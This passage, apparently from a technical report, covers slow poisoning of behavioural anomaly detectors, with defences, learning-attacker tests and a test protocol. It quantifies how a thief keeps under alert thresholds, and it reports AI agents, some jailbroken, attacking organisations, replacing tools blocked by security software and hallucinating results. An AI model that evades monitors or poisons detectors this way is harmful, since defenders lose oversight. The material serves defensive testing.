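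An attacker might try to poison the check as well. Marchal and colleagues suggest retraining it rarely, perhaps every six months, to give attackers fewer opportunities. The check's rejection rate stayed stable for three months without retraining, even though the main model retrained daily.

### Delaying admission

The detector can score Tuesday's record immediately but keep it out of the training data for a while. If investigators discover the theft during the wait, they can delete the record before the model learns from it.

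The wait also slows the poisoning, because the average lags further behind the rising count. With a wait of 20 working days, a day of 400 files passes only after about 493 working days. But when Ines legitimately moves to 80 files a day, she triggers alerts for 32 working days instead of 12. Known events such as a transfer therefore need a way to bypass the wait, with approval from someone other than the account's owner.

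A delay cannot prevent theft below the original limit, and if nobody examines the waiting records, it only postpones the poisoning.

### Does active learning defeat frog-boiling?

Dey and colleagues list active learning in their table as a solution to frog-boiling. It can work only if the system shows an analyst a poisoned record, the analyst recognises it as poisoned, and the label arrives in time to keep the record out of training.

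Suppose again that the company has 1,000 accounts like Ines's and an analyst reviews the ten highest scores each day. A thief who always goes up to the limit has a score of 25, which puts Ines's account in the top ten almost every day. An analyst who sees it there for a third straight week has good reason to call Ines. Labels can therefore stop the fastest version of the attack if the analyst sees the account's history and not just one day.

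The thief can respond by slowing down. If he stays 15 files above the moving average, about 26 other accounts score higher on a typical day, so he almost never reaches the top ten. A day of 400 files then passes after about 352 working days instead of 213, so reviewing high scores delays him by more than six months but does not stop him. In the Airbus design, his days could enter the store of benign examples without review.

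Kirichenko and colleagues thought an analyst might overlook the chosen pair in F-Secure's attack with unrelated launches, because its score ended up similar to those of many other events. Neither the Airbus team nor F-Secure tested whether analysts' labels stop slow poisoning. Labels could plausibly stop it only if analysts also examine records that the detector classifies as normal.

### When random audits help

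The simplest way to do this is to check a random sample of the records waiting for admission. If a share p of them is poison, k checks find at least one poisoned record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1%, 300 checks give a probability of about 95%. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 hours, or just over six shifts.

This assumes that the analyst always recognises poison. If the analyst recognises it only one time in five, the effective share falls to 0.2% and 300 checks have only a 45% chance of finding any. Raising that chance back to 95% takes about 1,500 checks. A better check therefore often helps more than a larger sample. An analyst can learn very little from a count of 55 files, but could expose the theft by comparing the files with the invoices Ines paid that day.

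It makes sense to direct some audits at the accounts whose baselines have risen most over several months and choose the rest at random. One thief active every day on one of 1,000 accounts supplies only 0.1% of all daily records, so a random sample needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of including one of the thief's. Every day in Ines's own baseline is poisoned, so checking a single day there is enough if the analyst recognises the theft.

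How much poisoned data an audit can miss without serious harm depends on the detector. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on supposedly normal data from the SWaT water plant. They added attack records amounting to 1% to 10% of the clean training data, chosen either at random or for their closeness to the average normal record. In a third test, they added noise to normal records, which did little harm. These detectors learn only from normal data, so the results are more relevant to behavioural baselines than results from classifiers are. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

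| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attacks missed with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local density of neighbouring records | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

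Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records to the training data lowered the nearest-record detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.34. This detector treats anything close to a training record as normal, so a few attacks in the training data can make it miss similar ones. The random split of the data probably made the drop larger, because it could put neighbouring moments of one attack into both the training and the test data.

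Isolation Forest's performance did not drop, but it had missed 42% of the attack records from the start. PCA's small loss does not contradict the earlier attack on a PCA traffic detector, because that attacker chose the added traffic to distort the model, while Ozbek and colleagues used existing attack records without optimising them. They also reset each threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, which few SOCs have.

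### Poison in the replay memory

A record in a replay memory is reused in every later update, so one mistake can keep doing harm. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a supervised classifier of network connections. The classifier learned benign traffic and seven types of attack in four stages, with a memory that held 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples of each class. The attacker could change the memory but not the model.

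The first attack gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, even with the smallest memory. The "1%" in the results is the size of the memory; the share of it that was poisoned was always 100%.

The collapse looks less surprising given that their model without any memory scored 0.0052. Benign traffic appeared only in the first stage, so the memory was the only source of benign examples after that, and wrong labels made it useless. When benign traffic appeared in every stage, as it would in a real network, the model without memory finished at 0.77. They did not try the attack under those conditions.

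Their second attack planted a hidden trigger, a fixed timing pattern that makes the classifier treat any connection carrying it as benign. They wrote the pattern into some stored connections and labelled those connections benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but in six of nine measurements the classifier missed at least 95% of the attacks carrying the pattern. The other three measurements gave unusable success rates of over 100%, because the calculation also counted errors that the newly added examples had not caused.

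A behavioural baseline has no attack labels to flip, so these figures may not carry over. But storing a record as normal has a similar effect to labelling it benign, and a thief who keeps his score low may get his records stored this way without access to the memory. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting stored records against tampering, auditing them and rechecking old labels, but they tested none of these measures. Audits take less work here because the memory is small. If five of 500 stored records are poisoned, a random check of 300 records has a 99% chance of finding at least one, again assuming that the analyst recognises it.

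### Comparing the new model with an old one

After retraining, the maintainer can compare the new model with an earlier one. A comparison with last week's model reveals little about slow poisoning. Suppose a thief raises Ines's count by 0.16 files per working day, the rate at which her honest work grew when it doubled over a year. Her 30-day average rises by 0.8 files a week, about as much as it would move by chance. Over 60 working days it rises by 9.6 files, which is 4.6 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such averages. A comparison with a trusted model from three months ago therefore reveals the rise, though someone still has to find its cause.

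A more sophisticated update rule does not remove this need. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied methods that limit how far each update can move from the previous model. They proved that no such method can guarantee a correct result when an attacker consistently shifts the data in a fixed share of updates. Their proof uses a one-number model that works like Ines's weighted average. If each update keeps a share c of the old average and the thief adds Δ files every day, the expected error after T updates is

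Δ(1 − c^T).

With Δ = 20 and c = 29/30, the average is 12.8 files too high after 30 days and 19 files too high after 90. A larger c delays the error but does not reduce its final size. Only c = 1 prevents the error, but it also stops the model from learning.

Rare attacks are easier to stop. Hu and Duan designed a check that compares two successive updates while cancelling out the influence of earlier ones. If the result is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates, since either could be the poisoned one. In image-recognition tests, the check found all 10 poisoned batches among 100. Frog-boiling is harder to stop because no single update stands out.

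F-Secure's attacks with unrelated launches show the same difference. Adding 345,466 false launches increased the density of very low scores about 30-fold, and Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that monitoring the model's thresholds would catch such a change. Adding 9,047 launches also helped a suspicious pair, but the effect could be mistaken for ordinary drift.

Comparison can also expose hidden triggers. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in a supervised classifier of network connections. They emphasise that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough, but at that level only 28% of password-guessing attacks with the trigger got past it, compared with 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. At 0.005%, a random audit would need to check about 60,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding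 a poisoned one.

To find the trigger, they trained a reference model on a small set of trusted data. They then changed one feature at a time and measured how easily each change made attacks look benign to each model. When features were ranked by how much the two models differed, the poisoned feature came first in two of the three reported cases and second in the other. Disabling the parts of the network that responded to the trigger, then retraining briefly on clean data, reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less in four of five cases. In the fifth, 26% of the attacks still passed.

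This result may not apply to baselines either. A classifier can learn a special rule from five records in 100,000, but those records have almost no weight in an average.

### Testing stored attacks before release

Before releasing an update, the maintainer can run recorded attacks through the new model with the threshold it will use. Weaker attacks give an earlier warning of poisoning. If the only recorded attack on Ines's account is a day of 400 files, the test passes for the first 213 working days of the fastest poisoning, but the new model misses a day of 90 files after 22 working days. Test sets should therefore include weak versions of each attack, and the maintainer should record the smallest one that the model still detects.

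Using weak attacks as tests also blocks more legitimate updates. When Ines moves to 80 files a day, a correct new baseline has to accept a day with 90, so someone has to retire that test. Guard rejected all 71 updates on one of Ndichu and Ozawa's streams, which shows what can happen if nobody reviews the rejections. A long run of rejected updates means either the data or the tests need attention.

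Testing a model on stored attacks cannot reveal a trigger that those attacks don't contain. The poisoned classifiers studied by Ariffin and colleagues and by Spelter and colleagues performed well on ordinary test data. Tests before release therefore complement the comparison with a trusted model but cannot replace it.

### Rolling back

If poisoned data gets past the other defences, the maintainer needs an earlier model to restore. The system must keep old models, their thresholds and a list of the records that trained each one. It should store them where the training process cannot overwrite them.

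After investigators find the date of the first hostile record, the maintainer restores the last model from before that date, removes the poisoned records and retrains on the rest. The maintainer must also remove the poisoned records from the replay memory and the store of false positives, because otherwise the next update will train the restored model on them again.

Until retraining is complete, the restored model lacks everything it learned after that version was saved. If the company moved 200 people to busier jobs in the meantime, the model will again raise false alerts about them. Keeping the approved changes in a separate list makes it quicker to restore them.

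Dating the first hostile record may be the hardest part. An intruder who has been in the network for years, like Volt Typhoon, may leave no clean model to restore. The maintainer must then build a new baseline from records that other evidence supports. For Ines's account, this could mean using only records from the days when the files she opened match the invoices she paid.

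## Testing the detector automatically with a learning attacker

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose an attack and adapted it by hand. Wagner and Soto, for example, needed a few hours to disguise one attack on one program. A detector that retrains every night changes faster than people can repeat this work, so a maintainer needs an attacker that adapts by itself.

### How an attacking program learns

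The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how useful the result was. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to increase the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. If each step is one working day and γ is 0.99, a reward on day 213 keeps only 12% of its value. A thief needs 213 days to get a day of 400 files past the 30-day window on Ines's account, so a tester who wants a program to learn slow poisoning must set γ closer to 1.

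Dey and colleagues trained their attacker with an actor-critic method. The actor assembles a command from a dictionary of basic commands and runs it on the target network. The system extracts facts from the response, such as addresses, open ports and software versions. The critic then estimates how much reward the program can still expect. In the standard form of the method, the actor learns from the advantage of each action,

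r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action and V(s′) its estimate afterwards. Suppose the critic expects 10 more points, and a scan earns 4 points and finds a server that raises the estimate to 12. With γ = 1, the advantage is 4 + 12 − 10 = 6, so the actor becomes more likely to run that scan in similar situations. A scan that costs one point and finds nothing has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely.

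Several copies of the program practise in separate, identical networks and contribute to one shared model. They occasionally try an action that looks inferior so that they can discover better ones. The dictionary holds basic commands instead of finished hacking tools, so the program can combine these commands in ways that do not match the signatures of popular tools.

### What the reward teaches

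Suppose a program earns 100 points for taking 400 files from Ines's account without an alert. Of the four speeds compared earlier, two files a day over 200 working days is the best choice, with an expected 67 points. If the program also loses 0.1 points for each planned day, the expected score for that plan falls to 47, and five files a day over 80 days becomes the best choice, with 53.

That small penalty for waiting makes the test easier for a detector that adds up the excess over time. The faster theft amounts to 5.6 standard deviations of Ines's normal total, compared with 3.5 for the slower one. The Airbus reward included such a penalty because the team wanted a fast attack.

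*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the choice of reward affects how a learning attacker performs. Attackers rewarded for progress towards their goal reached it more often than attackers following fixed scripts. Another learned attacker, whose reward did not explicitly include progress, lowered the defender's score but reached the goal less often.

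### Joint learning

In joint learning, the attacker acts on the network, and the defender scores the resulting events and links them into a graph. The defender then receives the attacker's graph of its actions, which is a complete and correct record of the attack, and the attacker receives the anomaly score.

The record gives the defender labelled attacks, which real companies rarely have. The defender can compare its reconstruction with the true graph and learn from the differences. The attacker can learn to choose actions that the detector scores low, and its successes show the maintainer which attacks the detector misses.

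A simple reward for this attacker would be

files taken − λ × anomaly score,

where λ sets the price of looking unusual. On Ines's account, every extra file raises the score by one. If λ is 0.5, each file still earns half a point, so the program takes as many as it can and ignores the alerts. If λ is 2, each file loses a point, so the program learns to take nothing. Neither resembles a careful thief. A large penalty for crossing the alert threshold works better here because it gives the program a reason to stay just below the limit.

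Access to the score also makes the attacker stronger than most real ones, who see at most whether someone reacts. This is reasonable for a worst-case test, but a maintainer should repeat the test with the score hidden to learn how much it helped the attacker.

Training two systems against each other can be unstable, since each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained a password-guessing attacker in a zero-sum game against a defender that could limit connections and set traps. Break-ins were much harder when the traps were effective and the defender could see the network well, but stable learning depended on careful choices of reward and training schedule. They simulated only one service, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show that it would work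 across a company.

### The Airbus experiment

The Airbus team planned three scenarios. In the ordinary attack, the detector is installed but switched off, and the attacking program looks for exposed machines and common vulnerabilities, as in a basic penetration test. The second scenario is the deception test described earlier, in which the detector's learning is switched off. The third is a poisoning test, in which the detector keeps learning. The team proposed to measure the attacking program by the share of the network's attack surface it explored and the number of actions it needed.

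The experiment used a simulated company with six zones, which held the internet connection, an online shop, employees' computers, a file server and other shared services, the administrators' systems, and a SOC that contained the detector. Software imitated employees' keyboard and mouse activity. Each machine produced about 100 events a second, and the whole company produced about 40 million measurements an hour. At 5 to 15 measurements per event, that is 7 to 22 machines.

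The attacking program first scanned the company's ports from outside. People then found a known vulnerability in the online shop and used it to alter its home page, so that an employee who visited the page downloaded a remote-control program. From that employee's computer, the attacking program scanned the internal network and found the file server. People copied confidential files from the server and erased their traces.

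The detector reduced two million events to the graph of a few dozen nodes described earlier. An accompanying timeline showed the attacker's address, the infected computer and the theft. It also showed the internal port scan, so the program had not hidden the one kind of action it controlled. At the stated rate, the company would produce two million events in less than an hour, which is too short to estimate false alerts per day.

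The trained program scored about 260 points on average over 100 actions, compared with 140 for a program that chose actions at random, so it had clearly learned something. But the reward favoured accurate scan results over stealth, so the score is not evidence that the program could deceive a detector. Dey and colleagues suggest that a human could probably not improve on the program's balance of efficiency and stealth, but they did not compare the two.

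Much of the planned test was missing. The feedback layer was unfinished, and the program automated only port scanning, which occurs in two of the attack's seven phases. In the joint-learning design, the program could read the anomaly score, but the paper reports no measured fall in that score as the attacker learned. It also gives no result for the poisoning scenario, so the claims about joint learning and frog-boiling remain untested.

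### What attacking programs can do now

Current programs can carry out whole intrusions. Most of them are agents built on large language models, whose training covers a great deal about software and networks. They adapt during an attack by using the results of their commands and do not need to practise on the target network first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to steal data from a company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

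In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a research network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

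These results are strong evidence that models can break in, but weak evidence that they can evade a behavioural detector. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no SOC and no real users, so there was little normal behaviour for a detector to learn or an attacker to imitate. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes closer to testing deception, since some of its agents altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, though this is different from imitating an employee for weeks.

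Criminals and spies already use attacking agents. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered a campaign in which its Claude Code agent attacked about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself and sent requests faster than any person could, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. The agent also hallucinated some results, so its operators had to check its reports.

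By 2026, AI agents were recovering from failures without help. Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig reconstructed. When a login failed, the agent found the error, rewrote its code and signed in 31 seconds later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that another agent attacked a European telecommunications company for more than two weeks, and wrote a replacement when security software blocked one of its tools. Much of that account comes from the agent's own records, and it is unclear whether the researchers checked the claimed thefts with the victims.

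Google's threat researchers found a system that compares software before and after a security update, writes an attack on the flaw the update fixes and launches it with no human involved. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that the researchers did not establish that these attacks produced the stolen data on the same server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google thinks current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but expects them to become stealthier.

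A fast agent should stand out against a baseline for Ines's account. If it copies 400 files in a minute, it exceeds her limit of 65 almost immediately. But a detector that counts the files only once a day would raise the alert after the theft. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which agents took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to collect passwords and other credentials. A test therefore needs both fast and patient attackers, and it should measure the time from the first hostile action to the alert.

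### When a failed attack is informative

Dey and colleagues recognised that testing with an automated attacker can reveal a weakness in a defence but cannot show that the defence is strong, because a weak attacker may fail even against a weak defence. For example, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on Zero Energy, and a tester who had only that model might have considered the network secure.

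A successful attack still needs checking, because the program may have exploited a fault in the test network. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the agent fake connections from inside the network, which gave it a better starting position than AISI intended. A tester should replay each successful attack and confirm that the same weakness exists in the real system.

Failure becomes more informative if the tester knows how often the attacker finds weaknesses that do exist. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the detector has a weakness of the kind under test, and let s be the probability that the attacker finds it. If the attack fails, the probability that there is a weakness falls to

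q(1 − s)/[q(1 − s) + 1 − q].

Suppose q is 50%. The attacker's failure lowers this probability to 44% if it finds only 20% of weaknesses, and to 9% if it finds 90%.

A tester can estimate s by planting weaknesses in copies of the detector. One copy might lack the baseline for folders, another might have too high a limit on one account, and a third might have a stored attack in its replay memory. If the program finds 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, its failure against the real detector is much stronger evidence that the detector is sound than if it finds only four. The estimate may still be too high, since weaknesses that a tester thinks to plant are probably easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

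Using several attackers helps if they miss different weaknesses. If two attackers each find 70% of weaknesses, miss them independently, and both find nothing, the probability that the detector has a weakness falls from 50% to 8%. If both learned from the same reward in the same simulator, they might miss exactly the same weaknesses, and the probability would be 23%, the same as with one attacker. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. The defenders completely blocked one simple attacker but did much worse against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The trained attacker reached the most goals on average, perhaps because it preferred a route with fewer observable steps.

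The tester should also state the attacker's budget, including its actions, simulated days, compute and access to anomaly scores. The Airbus program had about 100 actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec captured instructions for an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without approval, although the company's decoy system did not run the agent's tools. Real attacks can be cheap. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites* reports a security researcher's estimate that one operator spent about $50 on AI for each website it broke into.

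Recording an attacker's partial progress makes a failed attack more informative. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, which groups its 32 steps into nine milestones and allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A tester can then see whether an attacker stopped at the first step or ran out of tokens just before the goal.

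A few failed runs are weak evidence even for that attacker and budget. If 12 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which would cost about $9,900 at the median of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run.

### Checking the simulator

An attacker that learns in a simulator may find tricks that work only there, and a detector may succeed for reasons that do not hold on a real network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) identifies this gap between simulated and working networks as a recurring obstacle to automated defence. It trains its defender in an emulated network that runs real services, not a production network with real users and attackers.

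Canale checked his simulated company in several ways that other testers could copy, including comparing its logs with public records of real systems. The proportions of computing tasks that ended in each way were close to those in a Google record, and moving only 3.6% of the endings to another category would have made them match. But employees' activity was far too uniform, with a Gini coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. When Canale made the employees more varied, most detectors kept their ranking, but the share of attacks that Isolation Forest found fell from 34% to 16%.

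He also looked for clues that would reveal simulated attacks without any understanding of behaviour. A simple model that used only the identifiers in the logs ranked an attack event above a normal one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A model using only timing did so 63% of the time, and one using the content of events did so 72% of the time. Timing was therefore a weak clue that a learning attacker or detector might exploit, so this check should come before any training.

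Thresholds need a similar check, because choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates performance. Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others. The best fusion pipelines found almost the same share of attacks as before, but they exceeded the budget of ten false alerts a day in two to four of the seven worlds. A threshold that meets the budget on average can still overload analysts in a particular week.

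New attack types caused a much larger loss. Canale's complete pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types he had tuned its rules for, but 17% of attacks of the types he had kept out of tuning. A maintainer who tests only familiar attacks would greatly overestimate the detector. Attacks were also unrealistically frequent, at about 49 a day in a company of 200 people, so a much smaller share of alerts would be real in practice.

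Results were even worse on data from outside the simulator. The table gives the share of attacks found with at most ten false alerts a day.

| Data | Behaviour baselines alone | Signals combined, rare ones weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Canale's simulated company | 7% | 49% |
| CERT, a simulated company from another source | 53% | 30% |
| Real sign-in records from Los Alamos | 0% | 0% |
| Activity records from one computer in a DARPA exercise | 0% | 0% |

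Fusion outperformed the baselines in Canale's simulation, but this advantage does not hold in general. On the CERT data, the baselines found more insiders than fusion within the same alert budget. Canale emphasises that fusion produced far fewer false alerts on that data, which is true when each method uses its own threshold.

The Los Alamos data contained 1.05 billion sign-in events over 58 days, with 169 attacks by a hired team. Employees often signed in to machines they had never used, so the baselines produced about 32,000 false alerts a day. The fusion pipeline could not confirm suspicions because the data had only one kind of log and no table linking people to devices. The only detection within the budget came from adding a neural network that learned which sign-ins were likely. It was a single alert that covered 19 of the 169 attacks.

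On the DARPA data, the graph pipeline detected all three labelled attacks within 140 seconds of their start, but it also raised 109 false alerts a day. These two datasets lack much of the information Canale designed his pipelines to use, so fusion might still work in a company with complete logs. Even so, the results show that doing well in simulation cannot replace testing on the company's own logs.

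### A test protocol

The tester should begin with a staging network, a separate copy of the real network from which the attacker cannot reach real systems. The copy needs the same detection rules, models and thresholds as the original. When AISI tested its own systems with AI models, it used a staging environment whose defences exactly mirrored those in production.

Before the attacker starts, the tester should write down the thresholds, the alert budget, the attacker's budget and the result that would count as a failure of the detector. Someone who does not tune the detector should choose some attack types and keep them secret. The following runs test deception, poisoning and concept drift separately, then together.

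| Run | Detector's model | Honest work | Attacker | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fixed | Steady | Makes no attempt to hide | Whether the detector can find the attack at all |
| Deception | Fixed | Steady | Learns to avoid alerts | What the attacker gains before the first alert |
| Drift | One fixed copy and one that learns | Changes | Repeats recorded attacks | False alerts and lost detections |
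| Poisoning | Learns | Steady | Shifts the baseline, then attacks | Actions and days until the attack passes |
| Poisoning with drift | Learns | Changes | Shifts the baseline, then attacks | Whether honest changes help the attacker |
| Everything together | Learns, with all safeguards active | Changes | Chooses any method within its budget | Total loss, false alerts and analysts' time |

Each run should use the same honest events wherever possible. Canale's simulator can add an attack or a reorganisation to a simulated world without altering any other event, so any difference between two runs comes from that addition, not chance. In the poisoning runs, the tester should also send the final attack to a copy of the detector that never learned from the poisoned data. If that copy also misses the attack, deception alone may have been enough for it to succeed.

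To test the effect of drift, Canale simulated the launch of a new service, a reorganisation and a holiday. False alerts from his fusion pipeline rose from 30 to 35 a day, and the share of attacks found within the alert budget fell from 49% to 44%. False alerts from the baselines alone rose from 317 to 393. These losses are modest, but his main simulations lasted two days at most, too short to include gradual drift or slow poisoning, which take months.

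The combined runs are necessary because honest changes in work can help an attacker in ways that the separate tests miss. Suppose Ines moves from a job with 80 files a day to one with 40. A drift test raises no alert, because her detector ignores low counts. A poisoning test with steady work shows that a thief needs 14 working days to take 400 files if he always opens as many as the moving limit allows. But just after the move, the limit is still 105, so he can open 65 files on top of her 40 on the first day and has all 400 after six days. Neither Canale nor the Airbus team reported a test that combined poisoning with drift.

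Testing slow poisoning could take years in a real network, but it is practical in a simulator because a detector of this kind can process long runs quickly. Canale's company produced 415,040 events a day, and his graph pipeline processed about 93,000 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, a full year of events takes less than half an hour. A learning attacker that needs a thousand practice years would therefore take about 450 hours of processor time, plus the time to generate the events and run the attacker.

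Canale's nightly test creates a new simulated world and raises a warning if a main result is more than three standard deviations worse than its reference value. A maintainer could run a similar test and the stored attacks after each retraining, and the full protocol only every few months or after a major change to the detector. The reference values should stay fixed between full tests, because values updated from each night's results could drift along with a poisoned model.

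When the learning attacker succeeds, the maintainer should fix the weakness, add the attack to the stored tests, and retrain the attacker from scratch against the repaired detector. Rerunning the old policy only tests whether the repair stops the known attack, and a similar attack may work equally well. If the defender also trained on the attacker's records, the final evaluation needs a different attacker that the defender has not encountered.
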